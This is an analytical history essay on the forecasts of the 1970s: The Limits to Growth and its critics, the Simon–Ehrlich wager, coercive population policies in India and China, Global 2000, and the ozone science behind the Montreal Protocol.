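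Without delays, these restraints could slow growth gently. But a baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some carcinogens take twenty years to cause symptoms. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families become small enough to end growth. Meadows and colleagues compared growth with such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. When growth is fast, population and industry pass a sustainable level before the restraints take hold. The overshoot also uses up resources and damages soil, so the planet can support less, and population and industry fall.

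The team called its baseline the "standard run". It assumed no great change in how people behaved, and enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The team then added remedies, keeping the earlier ones in place down to the sixth row of this table:

| Change to the model | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling cuts new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
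| Pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |
| Separate run: population and capital held steady, with savings in resources and pollution | Deliberate limits, with no collapse before 2100 |

In the last run, average income settled at about half the American level of the time. When the team started a gentler version of these policies in 2000 instead of 1975 in the model, pollution rose further and resources were severely depleted.

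Meadows and colleagues insisted that they were offering projections of what their model produced under stated assumptions, not forecasts of what would happen. They deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and considered the model valid only until growth stops. But they also wrote that, without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that they had found no set of policies that avoided collapse without deliberate limits on growth. A reader could fairly take that as a conditional forecast. Even the sponsor later published an article titled *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*.

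The order of publication made the claims harder to check. According to the Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), Donella Meadows's non-technical summary became a bestseller before the team had finished its scientific report. Meadows and colleagues defended the early publication by arguing that governments were already making long-term decisions and could not wait for a perfect model.

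### The exhaustion formula

Before introducing World3, the team did a simpler calculation for individual minerals. Suppose that known reserves would last *s* years at the present annual use, *C*, so that they amount to *Cs*. If use grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *t* years is *C*(eʳᵗ − 1)/*r*. Setting this equal to *Cs* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*.

For chromium, *s* was 420 years and use was growing at 2.6% a year, so

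*t* = ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) / 0.026 = ln(11.92) / 0.026 ≈ 95 years.

With five times the reserves, *t* is ln(55.6) / 0.026, or about 154 years. The extra chromium would add 1,680 years at constant use, but only 59 if use grows exponentially. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to be reassured by a large reserve figure while use is growing.

A calculation that assumes use will keep growing at the same rate is a poor guide to when a mineral will run out. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it or switch to something else. Reserves also tend to grow when prices rise, because they include only known deposits that can be mined at a profit. Meadows and colleagues knew this, and ran a separate model of a chromium-like resource that included prices, better mining technology and substitution. In that model, use rose, peaked and fell to almost nothing after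 125 years. Doubling the reserves extended that to 145 years.

*The Limits to Growth* nevertheless included a table of what it called "probable" lifetimes for resources if consumption kept growing as it had been. It gave gold 9 years and petroleum 20, or 29 and 50 years with five times the known reserves. The 29 years for gold ended around 2000, when miners were producing more of it each year than in 1970. Critics have often said that the book predicted exhaustion by 1990. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, calls this a misconception, because the downturns in all the scenario graphs come after 2000. That is true of the World3 scenarios, but the table is a separate calculation, and its assumptions failed within a few decades.

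### The critics' case

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier world model in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, thinks the attack covered that book as well. Nordhaus mainly complained that Forrester had not estimated the relationships in the model from evidence, so its numbers looked more precise than they were. But in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he said the modellers' real contribution was trying to put into explicit, quantitative form what people had understood only as an impression.

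His more useful criticism came after the team published an update in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the argument to a small model of economic growth. Let *n* be population growth, *μ* the share of remaining resources used each year and *h* the rate of technological progress. With his figures for how much labour, capital, land and resources contribute to output, output per person grows at

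*g* = (*h* − 0.2*n* − 0.1*μ*) / 0.8.

The second term is the drag from more people sharing fixed land and limited resources, and the third is the drag from depletion. Nordhaus set *n* at 1% and *μ* at 0.5% a year. Without technological progress, output per person then shrinks by about 0.3% a year, leaving people roughly a quarter poorer after a century. With progress of 1% a year, it grows by about 0.9% a year, and people end up two and a half times as rich. Progress of only 0.25% a year is enough to keep output per person from falling, and rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2%.

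Nordhaus accepted that growth could end. He listed four "lethal conditions", any of which would bring stagnation or decline without the right kind of technological progress. Industry might have no substitute for a dwindling resource it needs, or farming no substitute for land. Population might rise with income until people were living at subsistence on shrinking resources. Or production might always emit a pollutant that becomes catastrophic above some threshold. Prices could signal such a scarcity but not cure it. He illustrated the pollution case with carbon dioxide. If doubling its concentration were catastrophic and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world economy could never grow much beyond its 1992 size. He added that nobody had shown those assumptions to be realistic.

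By this analysis, the team's tests with doubled resources or yields were not very informative, because if growth continues, a one-off improvement only delays collapse. World3 did not include steady technological progress, so collapse was close to being an assumption of the model.

Researchers at the University of Sussex had made a similar point in 1973, in a book published outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. They found that continuous technical progress in every part of the model postponed collapse indefinitely. They also objected that the MIT team had almost no evidence for how pollution, farming and industry affect each other on a global scale. Meadows and colleagues replied that the Sussex group was attacking "the straw man of perfection", since without such a model politicians would rely on vaguer ones in their heads. They were not surprised that exponential growth could continue once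 someone assumed "exponential technologies". They argued that technology arrives late, costs money and has side effects, and that markets do not automatically supply it whenever a limit approaches. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025), a history that largely sides with the MIT team, quotes both groups at length.

The reply about technology is good, but it applies equally to World3. Growth continues in the model if steady technological progress is included and ends if it isn't, so running the program cannot show which assumption is right. Over the past two centuries, Nordhaus's assumption has done better for metals and food. It is weaker for pollution, because nobody owns the atmosphere and no price rises as pollutants build up in it.

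Other critics showed that small changes to the inputs could greatly alter a World3 run. The physicist Graham Turner repeated some of those changes and agreed, but found that overshoot and collapse still followed. The 1992 update made a plainer mistake when it claimed that industrial output of $350 per person would provide European living standards. Dennis Meadows told Nordhaus that the figure should have referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus estimated that this correction reduced the error from a factor of 58 to a factor of 11.

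### Fifty years of data

In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared real-world data with three scenarios from the 1972 book: the standard run, one with comprehensive new technology and one with a stabilized world. The standard run fitted best each time.

Herrington used a later version of World3 and added the scenario with doubled resources. She compared the model with data on ten variables, ending between 2015 and 2020, and checked both how far apart they were and whether they were changing at similar rates. This time the doubled-resources and technology scenarios fitted best, and the stabilized-world scenario fitted worst. The doubled-resources scenario ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the technology scenario ends in milder declines. In a summary for the Club of Rome, Herrington wrote that she could not tell which of these two the world was following, because they diverge mainly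 after 2020.

Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit the data better. This reduced the overall error by 18%. In the new run, resource depletion ended growth and caused a collapse between 2024 and 2030. There are good reasons to doubt that date. The fit became worse for food and human welfare, and the best-fitting values included a labour force participation rate of 102%, which is impossible. The data were also weakest for the two possible causes of collapse, with fossil fuel use standing in for all non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide concentration for all pollution. Nebel and colleagues also warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that the model holds only while the curves are still rising.

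These studies are evidence against the claim that events have already refuted World3, but they are very weak evidence that a collapse is coming. The scenarios that end in collapse and those that end in mild decline follow similar paths until about 2020, so data up to then hardly help to distinguish them. The restraints that are supposed to end growth matter most after the period the data cover. Herrington also compared World3's scenarios only with one another, and a simple extrapolation of past trends, with no collapse in it, might have fitted the data just as well.

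Some of the book's simpler extrapolations are easier to judge. MacNeil notes that the team projected a world population of 7 billion for about 2002, when the actual figure was about 6.3 billion. One of the Sussex critics had expected the projection to be too low. The team also calculated that the world would be desperately short of farmland before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. The shortage never came, because population growth slowed and higher yields reduced the land needed per person.

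### The wager

The Limits to Growth had also predicted that most important minerals would be extremely expensive within a century. The economist Julian Simon thought raw materials would get cheaper, because scarcity gives people a reason to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he offered to bet on it, and Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him.

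The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The basket lost more than half its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

Simon was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a cartel that had been supporting the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about six in ten of the ten-year periods since 1900. A single ten-year bet on five metals could not settle whether resources limit growth. Nor does the 2010 finding show that Ehrlich was right about the long run, because the periods overlap, so a century of data contains only about ten independent decades, and prices can rise slowly through most of them and then lose the gains in a few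 sharp falls.

Metal prices also leave out damage that nobody pays for. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, not physical conditions.

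## What policies and what backlash followed the forecasts of the 1970s?

By 1990, India had sterilised millions of people under duress, China had introduced its one-child policy, and the United States had declared that population growth was not in itself a problem. Fear of overpopulation, or a reaction against it, influenced all three decisions. The influence of Ehrlich and the MIT team is harder to judge, because India and China both had birth-control programmes before either book came out.

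### India's Emergency

India adopted family planning as national policy in 1952, sixteen years before *The Population Bomb*. At first, middle-class volunteers visited villages to explain contraception to women, who often ignored them, according to the history *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*. Officials later set numerical targets and paid people who accepted contraception and those who recruited them. In the later 1960s, amid food shortages, Western funders and the Indian government made population control a central aim of development. The World Bank provided $66 million and the United States tied food aid to sterilisation targets, according to the Madhyamam newspaper report *The Muslim village that bore West-funded forced sterilisation during Emergency*.

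In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an Emergency, which suspended parliamentary democracy until March 1977. Her son Sanjay took up sterilisation as his main cause. The historian Matthew Connelly, quoted in Bet On It's *India, 1977*, writes that officials made sterilisation a condition for irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, medical care and promotion at work. *The Emergency and politics of the body* (Aiyar, 2025) reports that doctors carried out 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

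Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports more than eight million sterilisations in 1976–77, most within six months. The drives fell hardest on poor people and lower castes. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, the programme exceeded its target of 4.3 million by 190%. That would be about 12.5 million operations, so the figure must mean 190% *of* the target, or about 8.2 million.

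Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, welcomed India's sterilisation campaign: "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." The quotation appears in Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), a partisan article that largely blames American foundations. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, a study of the official inquiry's archive, puts more weight on domestic politics. Gandhi was promising to end poverty, and her government treated sterilisation as a technical fix for it. The two explanations are compatible, since foreign donors helped pay for a system of targets and rewards that Indian leaders then chose to run by force.

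Ehrlich's part is less clear. Dorling (2026) states in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, published in Nature, that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged India's mass sterilisations, but names no Indian official who acted on it. The programme, its targets and much of its foreign support were older than the book. But Kovarik (2026), in the sympathetic *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, acknowledges that Ehrlich had been willing to consider forced sterilisation if voluntary methods failed. He helped to make coercion a respectable idea in the West, which is a serious charge even if no Indian official had read him.

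Indian voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977. Downie (2023), in *India Adopts Compulsory Birth Control*, considers sterilisation a significant cause of her defeat, though the loss of civil rights also gave people reason to vote against her. The next government returned to voluntary family planning. Officials also stopped concentrating on men, 6.2 million of whom had been sterilised in 1976, and women now account for 93% of sterilisations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

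### Song Jian's target

*The Limits to Growth* is more directly linked to China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Greenhalgh (2003) argued that the policy's main ideas came from Western science, above all from the Club of Rome. Her account centers on Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

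In 1978 Song attended a congress on automatic control in Helsinki. Greenhalgh describes the mood there as almost messianic about what control theory could do for the world's problems. Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* quotes that description to question the Club of Rome's role. Song brought the Club's way of thinking home and adapted it. Just as an engineer guiding a missile fixes the target and then calculates the course, Song's group decided that China's best population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and then calculated that reaching it would take a total fertility rate (the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates) close to one.

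The weak point of Song's proposal was its target of 700 million people, which no calculation could show was the right number. China already had about a billion people, so he was asking for a fall of roughly 30% within a century. The MIT team had at least published several scenarios and called them projections, while Song offered one goal and one way to reach it. According to Law & Liberty, he does not seem to have known that many Western scientists disputed the Club of Rome's findings, although the Sussex critique was already five years old.

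Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, concluded that Song persuaded China's leaders that they had no alternative to limiting nearly every couple to one child. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, accept much of her account but give Song a smaller role. The leaders began considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections, which began in 1979. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted income per person to rise quickly, which is easier when fewer people share the income. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth control, also pushed for the policy. On this reading, Song gave the leaders a scientific justification for something they already wanted. Whyte, Wang and Cai add that the record of the decision is still unclear, so nobody can settle how much difference he made. His most likely influence was on how strict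 the limit became, because he used his access to computers and his political connections to dominate the demographers who might have argued for two children.

The one-child limit was also unnecessary by the government's own standard. Demographers showed in 1985 that a two-child limit, combined with later marriage, could have kept the population under the official ceiling of 1.2 billion in 2000 (Whyte 2015, *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*). Chinese fertility had already fallen from nearly 6 births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. It was about 1.5 in 2015, so about 70% of the fall since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began.

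The Chinese state was already coercive before 1980. From the early 1970s it allowed urban couples two children and rural couples three, and local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles to catch unauthorised pregnancies early. But the fall in fertility before 1980 undermines the case for going further that year. In 1983 Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility only fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because a new marriage law made it easier to marry young.

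Defenders of China's one-child policy often claim that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study for the country's birth-planning commission, which projected births to 1998 by extending a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 and 1970. The projection exceeded actual births by 338 million. Later users moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980 and raised the total to 400 million. The projected birth rate for 1998 was 28.4 per thousand people. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme, the average had fallen to 22.0 by 1998.

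The one-child policy lasted 35 years, through several changes of leader, until October 2015. It is among the longest-lasting and most harmful policies that warnings about catastrophe have influenced.

### Global 2000

In May 1977 President Carter ordered a study of population, resources and the environment up to the end of the century. Thirteen federal agencies worked on the resulting *Global 2000 Report*, which came out in 1980. It stated that "if present trends continue", the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically, and its people poorer in many ways. The projection assumed no change in policy, but Newsweek presented it as a look at the real future, with the Earth "slowly dying". According to Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak*, Carter set up a Cabinet-level task force to respond, and 17 environmental groups thought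 the report was, if anything, too cheerful.

The report's critics were not all conservatives. A review in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century* found many internal inconsistencies in the report and complained that it emphasised some conclusions selectively. The best-known rebuttal was *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), which Simon edited with the futurist Herman Kahn. It called the report's predictions ["dead wrong"](University of Oregon's *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn, "Introduction*).

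The rebuttal was as policy-motivated as the report. In a May 1983 paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Simon announced that Heritage was sponsoring a study to refute the report. He also attacked bills in Congress to create government offices for population and resource planning. The paper is in the Reagan Library's *Global 2000* folder. But Simon's side had the stronger case on prices and energy. *Global 2000* projected that the real price of minerals other than fuels would rise by 5% a year, just before the decade in which Ehrlich lost his bet on metals. It also projected that American energy use would reach 160 quadrillion BTU in 2000, but actual use was a little under 100.

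Moore (1985), in *Half-Truths and Consequences*, another Heritage paper, tried to trace the effects of *Global 2000* on policy. The head of the US foreign aid agency cited the report in 1981 when he asked Congress for $253 million for population programmes. American spending on forestry abroad rose from $71 million in 1979 to $124 million in 1983, and a forestry specialist told Moore that aid officials had used the report to argue for the money. Moore wanted to show that bad forecasts do damage, so he had a reason to exaggerate their influence, and not all his details are reliable. He writes that *Global 2000* forecast a 5% annual rise in food prices from 1970 to 2000, which would more than quadruple them, but Simon quotes the report as forecasting that they would double.

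### The reversal at Mexico City

The Reagan administration broke with this outlook at a United Nations population conference in Mexico City in August 1984. Its policy statement of 13 July, in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)* folder, called population growth "a neutral phenomenon" and blamed "unsound, extremist scenarios" for contributing to an overreaction in the 1960s and 1970s. The administration argued that free markets raise living standards and that birth rates then fall without compulsion. It still accepted that the world's population could not grow exponentially for ever, and it promised to keep supporting voluntary family planning.

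Officials had fought over the wording. A draft of 3 July, in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (3)* folder, condemned a "pseudo-scientific pessimism" in the West, but the word "pseudo-scientific" was gone ten days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican wrote to the White House to defend the old policy, which they called a 20-year-old bipartisan agreement. Most of the White House plan was adopted anyway, and Richard Benedick, the State Department's coordinator for population, asked for another post, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1989, Volume XLI*.

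The failed forecasts gave the White House an argument, but they were probably not its main motive. The administration already favoured free markets and opposed abortion, and the statement also barred American money from foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion as family planning. In the Heritage Foundation's *Treating People as an Asset*, Simon complained that opponents had shifted the debate from the draft's economic argument to abortion, which took up two sentences. The abortion rule was the part that people remembered. Since 1993 each Democratic president has lifted it and each Republican president has restored it, so it has not been a durable policy. The economic argument was official doctrine for less time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994) reported that American diplomats were leading efforts to slow population growth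 at the next conference, in Cairo.

### Ehrlich's reputation in 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Writers who differed on most other parts of his career agreed that the famines he had predicted never came. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quoted the dates he gave for them, 1970 to 1985, and called him a professional misanthrope. A second Washington Examiner article, *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026), held him partly responsible for "apocalyptic environmentalism" and counted former vice president and climate campaigner Al Gore among his heirs.

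Ehrlich's colleagues remembered him differently. In Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), the climate scientist Chris Field credited him with showing that a great scientist could also be a great advocate. Kovarik called the warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and noted that Norman Borlaug, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for breeding better wheat, had also thought the new crops offered only a temporary reprieve. That is a fair defence of Ehrlich's concern about population, but not of his certainty that the famines he predicted were unavoidable.

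Dorling criticised Ehrlich from the left, and went after his best-known formula:

*I* = *P* × *A* × *T*,

where *I* is environmental impact, *P* population, *A* consumption per person and *T* the damage done per unit of consumption. Since *A* is total consumption *C* divided by *P*, Dorling cancels *P*, gets *I* = *C* × *T*, and concludes that impact has nothing to do with population numbers. The algebra is right but the conclusion doesn't follow. Total consumption is itself *P* × *A*, so if consumption per person stays the same, twice as many people consume twice as much.

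Critics regularly use the failed dates to argue against later warnings. Simon's 1983 paper tied *Global 2000* to both *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, which was partly fair because Anne Ehrlich and Jay Forrester had both advised on *Global 2000*. Kovarik quotes the New York Times columnist Clyde Haberman in 2015: "As you may have noticed, England is still with us. So is India." Virginia Institute's *Chicken Little Was Wrong* uses the errors of *Global 2000* against "doomsayers" as a group, and Ridley uses the one-child policy against "Western greens."

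None of these writers shows that the argument worked. To show that, they would have to distinguish people who trusted environmental scientists less because the famines never came from people who already disliked regulation and found Ehrlich useful. The evidence from the early 1980s, soon after the forecasts failed, mostly suggests that the argument didn't work. Moore himself reported that the Sierra Club had doubled its membership since *Global 2000* appeared, and that Congress gave population programmes $290 million in the autumn of 1984, just after Mexico City. Three years later the same administration signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Richard Benedick was one of the officials who had pressed hardest for it.

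## How did ozone research lead to a treaty before the science was settled?

Benedick became the chief American negotiator on the ozone layer in 1985, the year after the Mexico City conference. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs had destroyed any ozone. The negotiators relied on a chemical theory and on computer models whose estimates had risen and fallen for a decade. The models turned out to have understated the damage.

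### The chlorine cycle

Ozone, a form of oxygen, is most abundant in the stratosphere, about 25 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee, in testimony titled *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the people who discovered the threat to ozone were working on other things. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying NASA rocket exhaust when they worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere.

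Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, found one the next year. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. They drift upwards until they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine to start again. Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), said in the talk *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that one chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before some other process removes it from the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine compounds last about a century, so ozone would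 keep falling for some time even if all releases stopped at once.

### Rowland's call for a ban

Molina and Rowland did not choose their research question to make a case against CFCs, but a policy aim did shape how they publicized their findings. In September 1974, three months after their paper appeared in *Nature*, they used a meeting of the American Chemical Society to call for an end to CFC releases, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

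Many chemists thought that this went beyond a scientist's job. Rowland replied that a science good enough to make predictions was of little use if everyone then waited for them to come true. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, speculated that he was working for the KGB. For about a decade, university chemistry departments rarely invited him to speak. He, Molina and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

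News coverage between 1976 and 1978 led millions of Americans to stop buying CFC sprays, and the market collapsed before any federal rule took effect, as Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001. Federal agencies banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants, whereas refrigerators and air conditioners had no such ready substitute.

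Congress had also lowered the standard of proof. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health, without having to show that harm had occurred. In the terms of Rudner's argument, Congress had decided that missing a real danger would be much worse than acting on a false alarm.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, wanted a higher standard of evidence. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

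### Ten years of changing estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The predicted ozone loss changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring, in the laboratory, how fast the models' more than one hundred reactions went. In 1977, for example, a reaction between nitric oxide and a hydrogen compound proved far faster than modellers had assumed, which raised the predicted loss. Later measurements of other reactions lowered it again.

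The 1976 report gave a central estimate of 7% ozone loss, with a range of 2 to 20%, and every later estimate fell within that range. But to outsiders the experts seemed to change their minds every few years, and anyone who remembered only the 7% had reason to feel misled.

Supporters and opponents of regulation both used the estimates. The 1976 report found the danger real but advised waiting up to two years before regulating, and newspapers disagreed about whether the academy supported or opposed a ban on aerosols. In 1980, soon after the highest estimate, the EPA announced that it was considering a limit on all CFC production. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the limit and, as the estimates fell, argued that there was plenty of time for more research. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

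When the estimates fell, it was reasonable to worry less, but not by as much as the industry suggested. The academy's figures assumed steady emissions, but by 1984 emissions were growing again. According to Albritton, they rose rapidly until 1974, levelled off and fell slightly until about 1983, and then grew by several per cent a year. At 3% a year, emissions would be about nine times as high after 75 years. Models at the time projected that this growth would destroy roughly 10% of global ozone within that period, compared with at most about 2% if countries froze their emissions. By the mid-1980s, the industry's growth affected the forecast more than most of the remaining disputes about reaction rates did.

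### The hole and the single assessment

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem. Its members promised to cooperate on research, but they could not agree on any cuts.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. According to Benedick, the three scientists had hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed too fantastic. NASA scientists have since explained that the software for American satellites flagged such low readings as suspect but kept them, and that they were already checking the readings when the British paper appeared. Benedick repeats a well-known story that the satellites missed the hole because the software automatically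 rejected the readings.

The models did not predict the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air in the stratosphere, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the surfaces of the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring. Scientists did not yet know this in 1985, and some suspected that a change in the winds or in the Sun's activity had caused the hole.

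Several governments and agencies had been publishing their own ozone assessments, which gave different numbers, so a negotiator could cite whichever was most convenient. Robert Watson, a chemist who managed ozone research at NASA, organised a single international assessment to replace them. Benedick counts about 150 scientists, who worked for more than a year and produced three volumes totalling nearly 1,100 pages. The report had credibility because so many of the field's specialists wrote it. It also had what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, because its sponsors included the European Commission and the West German research ministry. European governments were then the main opponents of controls on CFCs, but they could not easily dismiss a report they had helped to pay for as American propaganda.

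### What the negotiators relied on

According to Albritton, the scientists' figures for particular latitudes persuaded negotiators more than the global averages did. Even if the world froze its emissions, the models projected that over the next 75 years ozone would fall by less than 1% at the equator, by 4% at the latitude of Madrid or New York, and by as much as 7% at that of Oslo. They also projected a loss of up to 25% in the upper stratosphere, which would cool it by about 5°C and might change how the air there circulates. Scientists told the negotiators that, because the chemicals last so long, a modest cut at once would do more good than a drastic one later.

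The scientists advised that a freeze might not be enough and that "acceptable limits" would require a substantial cut. They considered ozone losses acceptable if they were no larger than natural variation. They set the limit for warming near the ground at a quarter of the warming they expected from carbon dioxide. Both limits are sensible, but neither follows from the chemistry. Jeffrey would have had the scientists report the losses and leave the limits to the diplomats. The advisers instead built a value judgement into their recommendation, though they stated it plainly.

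The Antarctic hole was not part of the official case for the treaty, because scientists still disagreed about its cause. As of early 1987, measurements from the rest of the world had not confirmed the predicted harm either. Satellites and some ground instruments suggested that ozone was falling high in the stratosphere. Sceptics replied that the satellite sensors drifted, that dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico distorted the ground readings, and that six or seven years were too few to establish a trend. Benedick adds that thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at the Earth's surface even showed a decrease.

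Benedick and Albritton agree about the official case, and they were in a position to know. But the ozone hole probably affected the negotiators. Benedick calls it alarming, and it must have made delay harder to defend at home. Both men also hoped that governments would act on climate change before its effects were unmistakable, so they had a reason to emphasise how much had been achieved on theory alone.

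### The fight over controls

The twelve countries of the European Community led the opposition. Benedick says they took much of their data from a few chemical companies, whose executives sometimes sat on official delegations. His team came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. He was negotiating against these governments, so his view of their motives is partisan, but the letterhead is hard to explain without industry influence.

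American companies supported controls sooner. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, the Alliance, by then a coalition of about 500 companies, accepted international controls. Benedick attributes this shift to the growing scientific consensus. The companies also feared a strict American law that would not bind their European competitors, and later cost-benefit studies make the American position look less selfless than it does in his account.

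Benedick says that in 1985 the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association replaced the money. The association didn't want controls either, but its members wanted the uncertainty resolved so that they could plan. Tobacco companies, by contrast, had funded research in the hope that the question of whether smoking was harmful would stay open. Knowing who sponsored a study is therefore little help in judging it unless one also knows what the sponsor wanted from the research.

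In 1987 some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick replaced. They played down the danger and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. Benedick had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, partly to avoid giving opponents an easy target.

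Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of those levels by 1994 and 50% by 1999. It also covered three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. These compounds destroy ozone about ten times as effectively as chlorine compounds.

### Confirmation, and DuPont's change of position

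While the diplomats were finishing the text, research aircraft were flying into the Antarctic hole. Their instruments recorded a steep fall in ozone where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the two reactions above, rose steeply. The first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 a panel that Watson chaired published a reanalysis of the world's ozone records. The panel found that ozone had fallen by about 2 to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere, including North America and Europe, between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

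The models had predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions, so the loss already observed meant the new treaty was clearly too weak. Benedick explains why in terms of the concentration of chlorine in the atmosphere. Its natural level was 0.6 parts per billion, and no effect on Antarctic ozone was evident until it passed about 2. By 1988 it was at 3 and rising. Holding it at 3 would have made the hole permanent, and if emissions were only halved, it would keep rising.

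Benedick thinks the negotiators' caution was vindicated. They were right to act, but they could not have known whether the models overstated or understated the danger. If the models had overstated it, the decision would have been just as reasonable but would now look like an expensive mistake.

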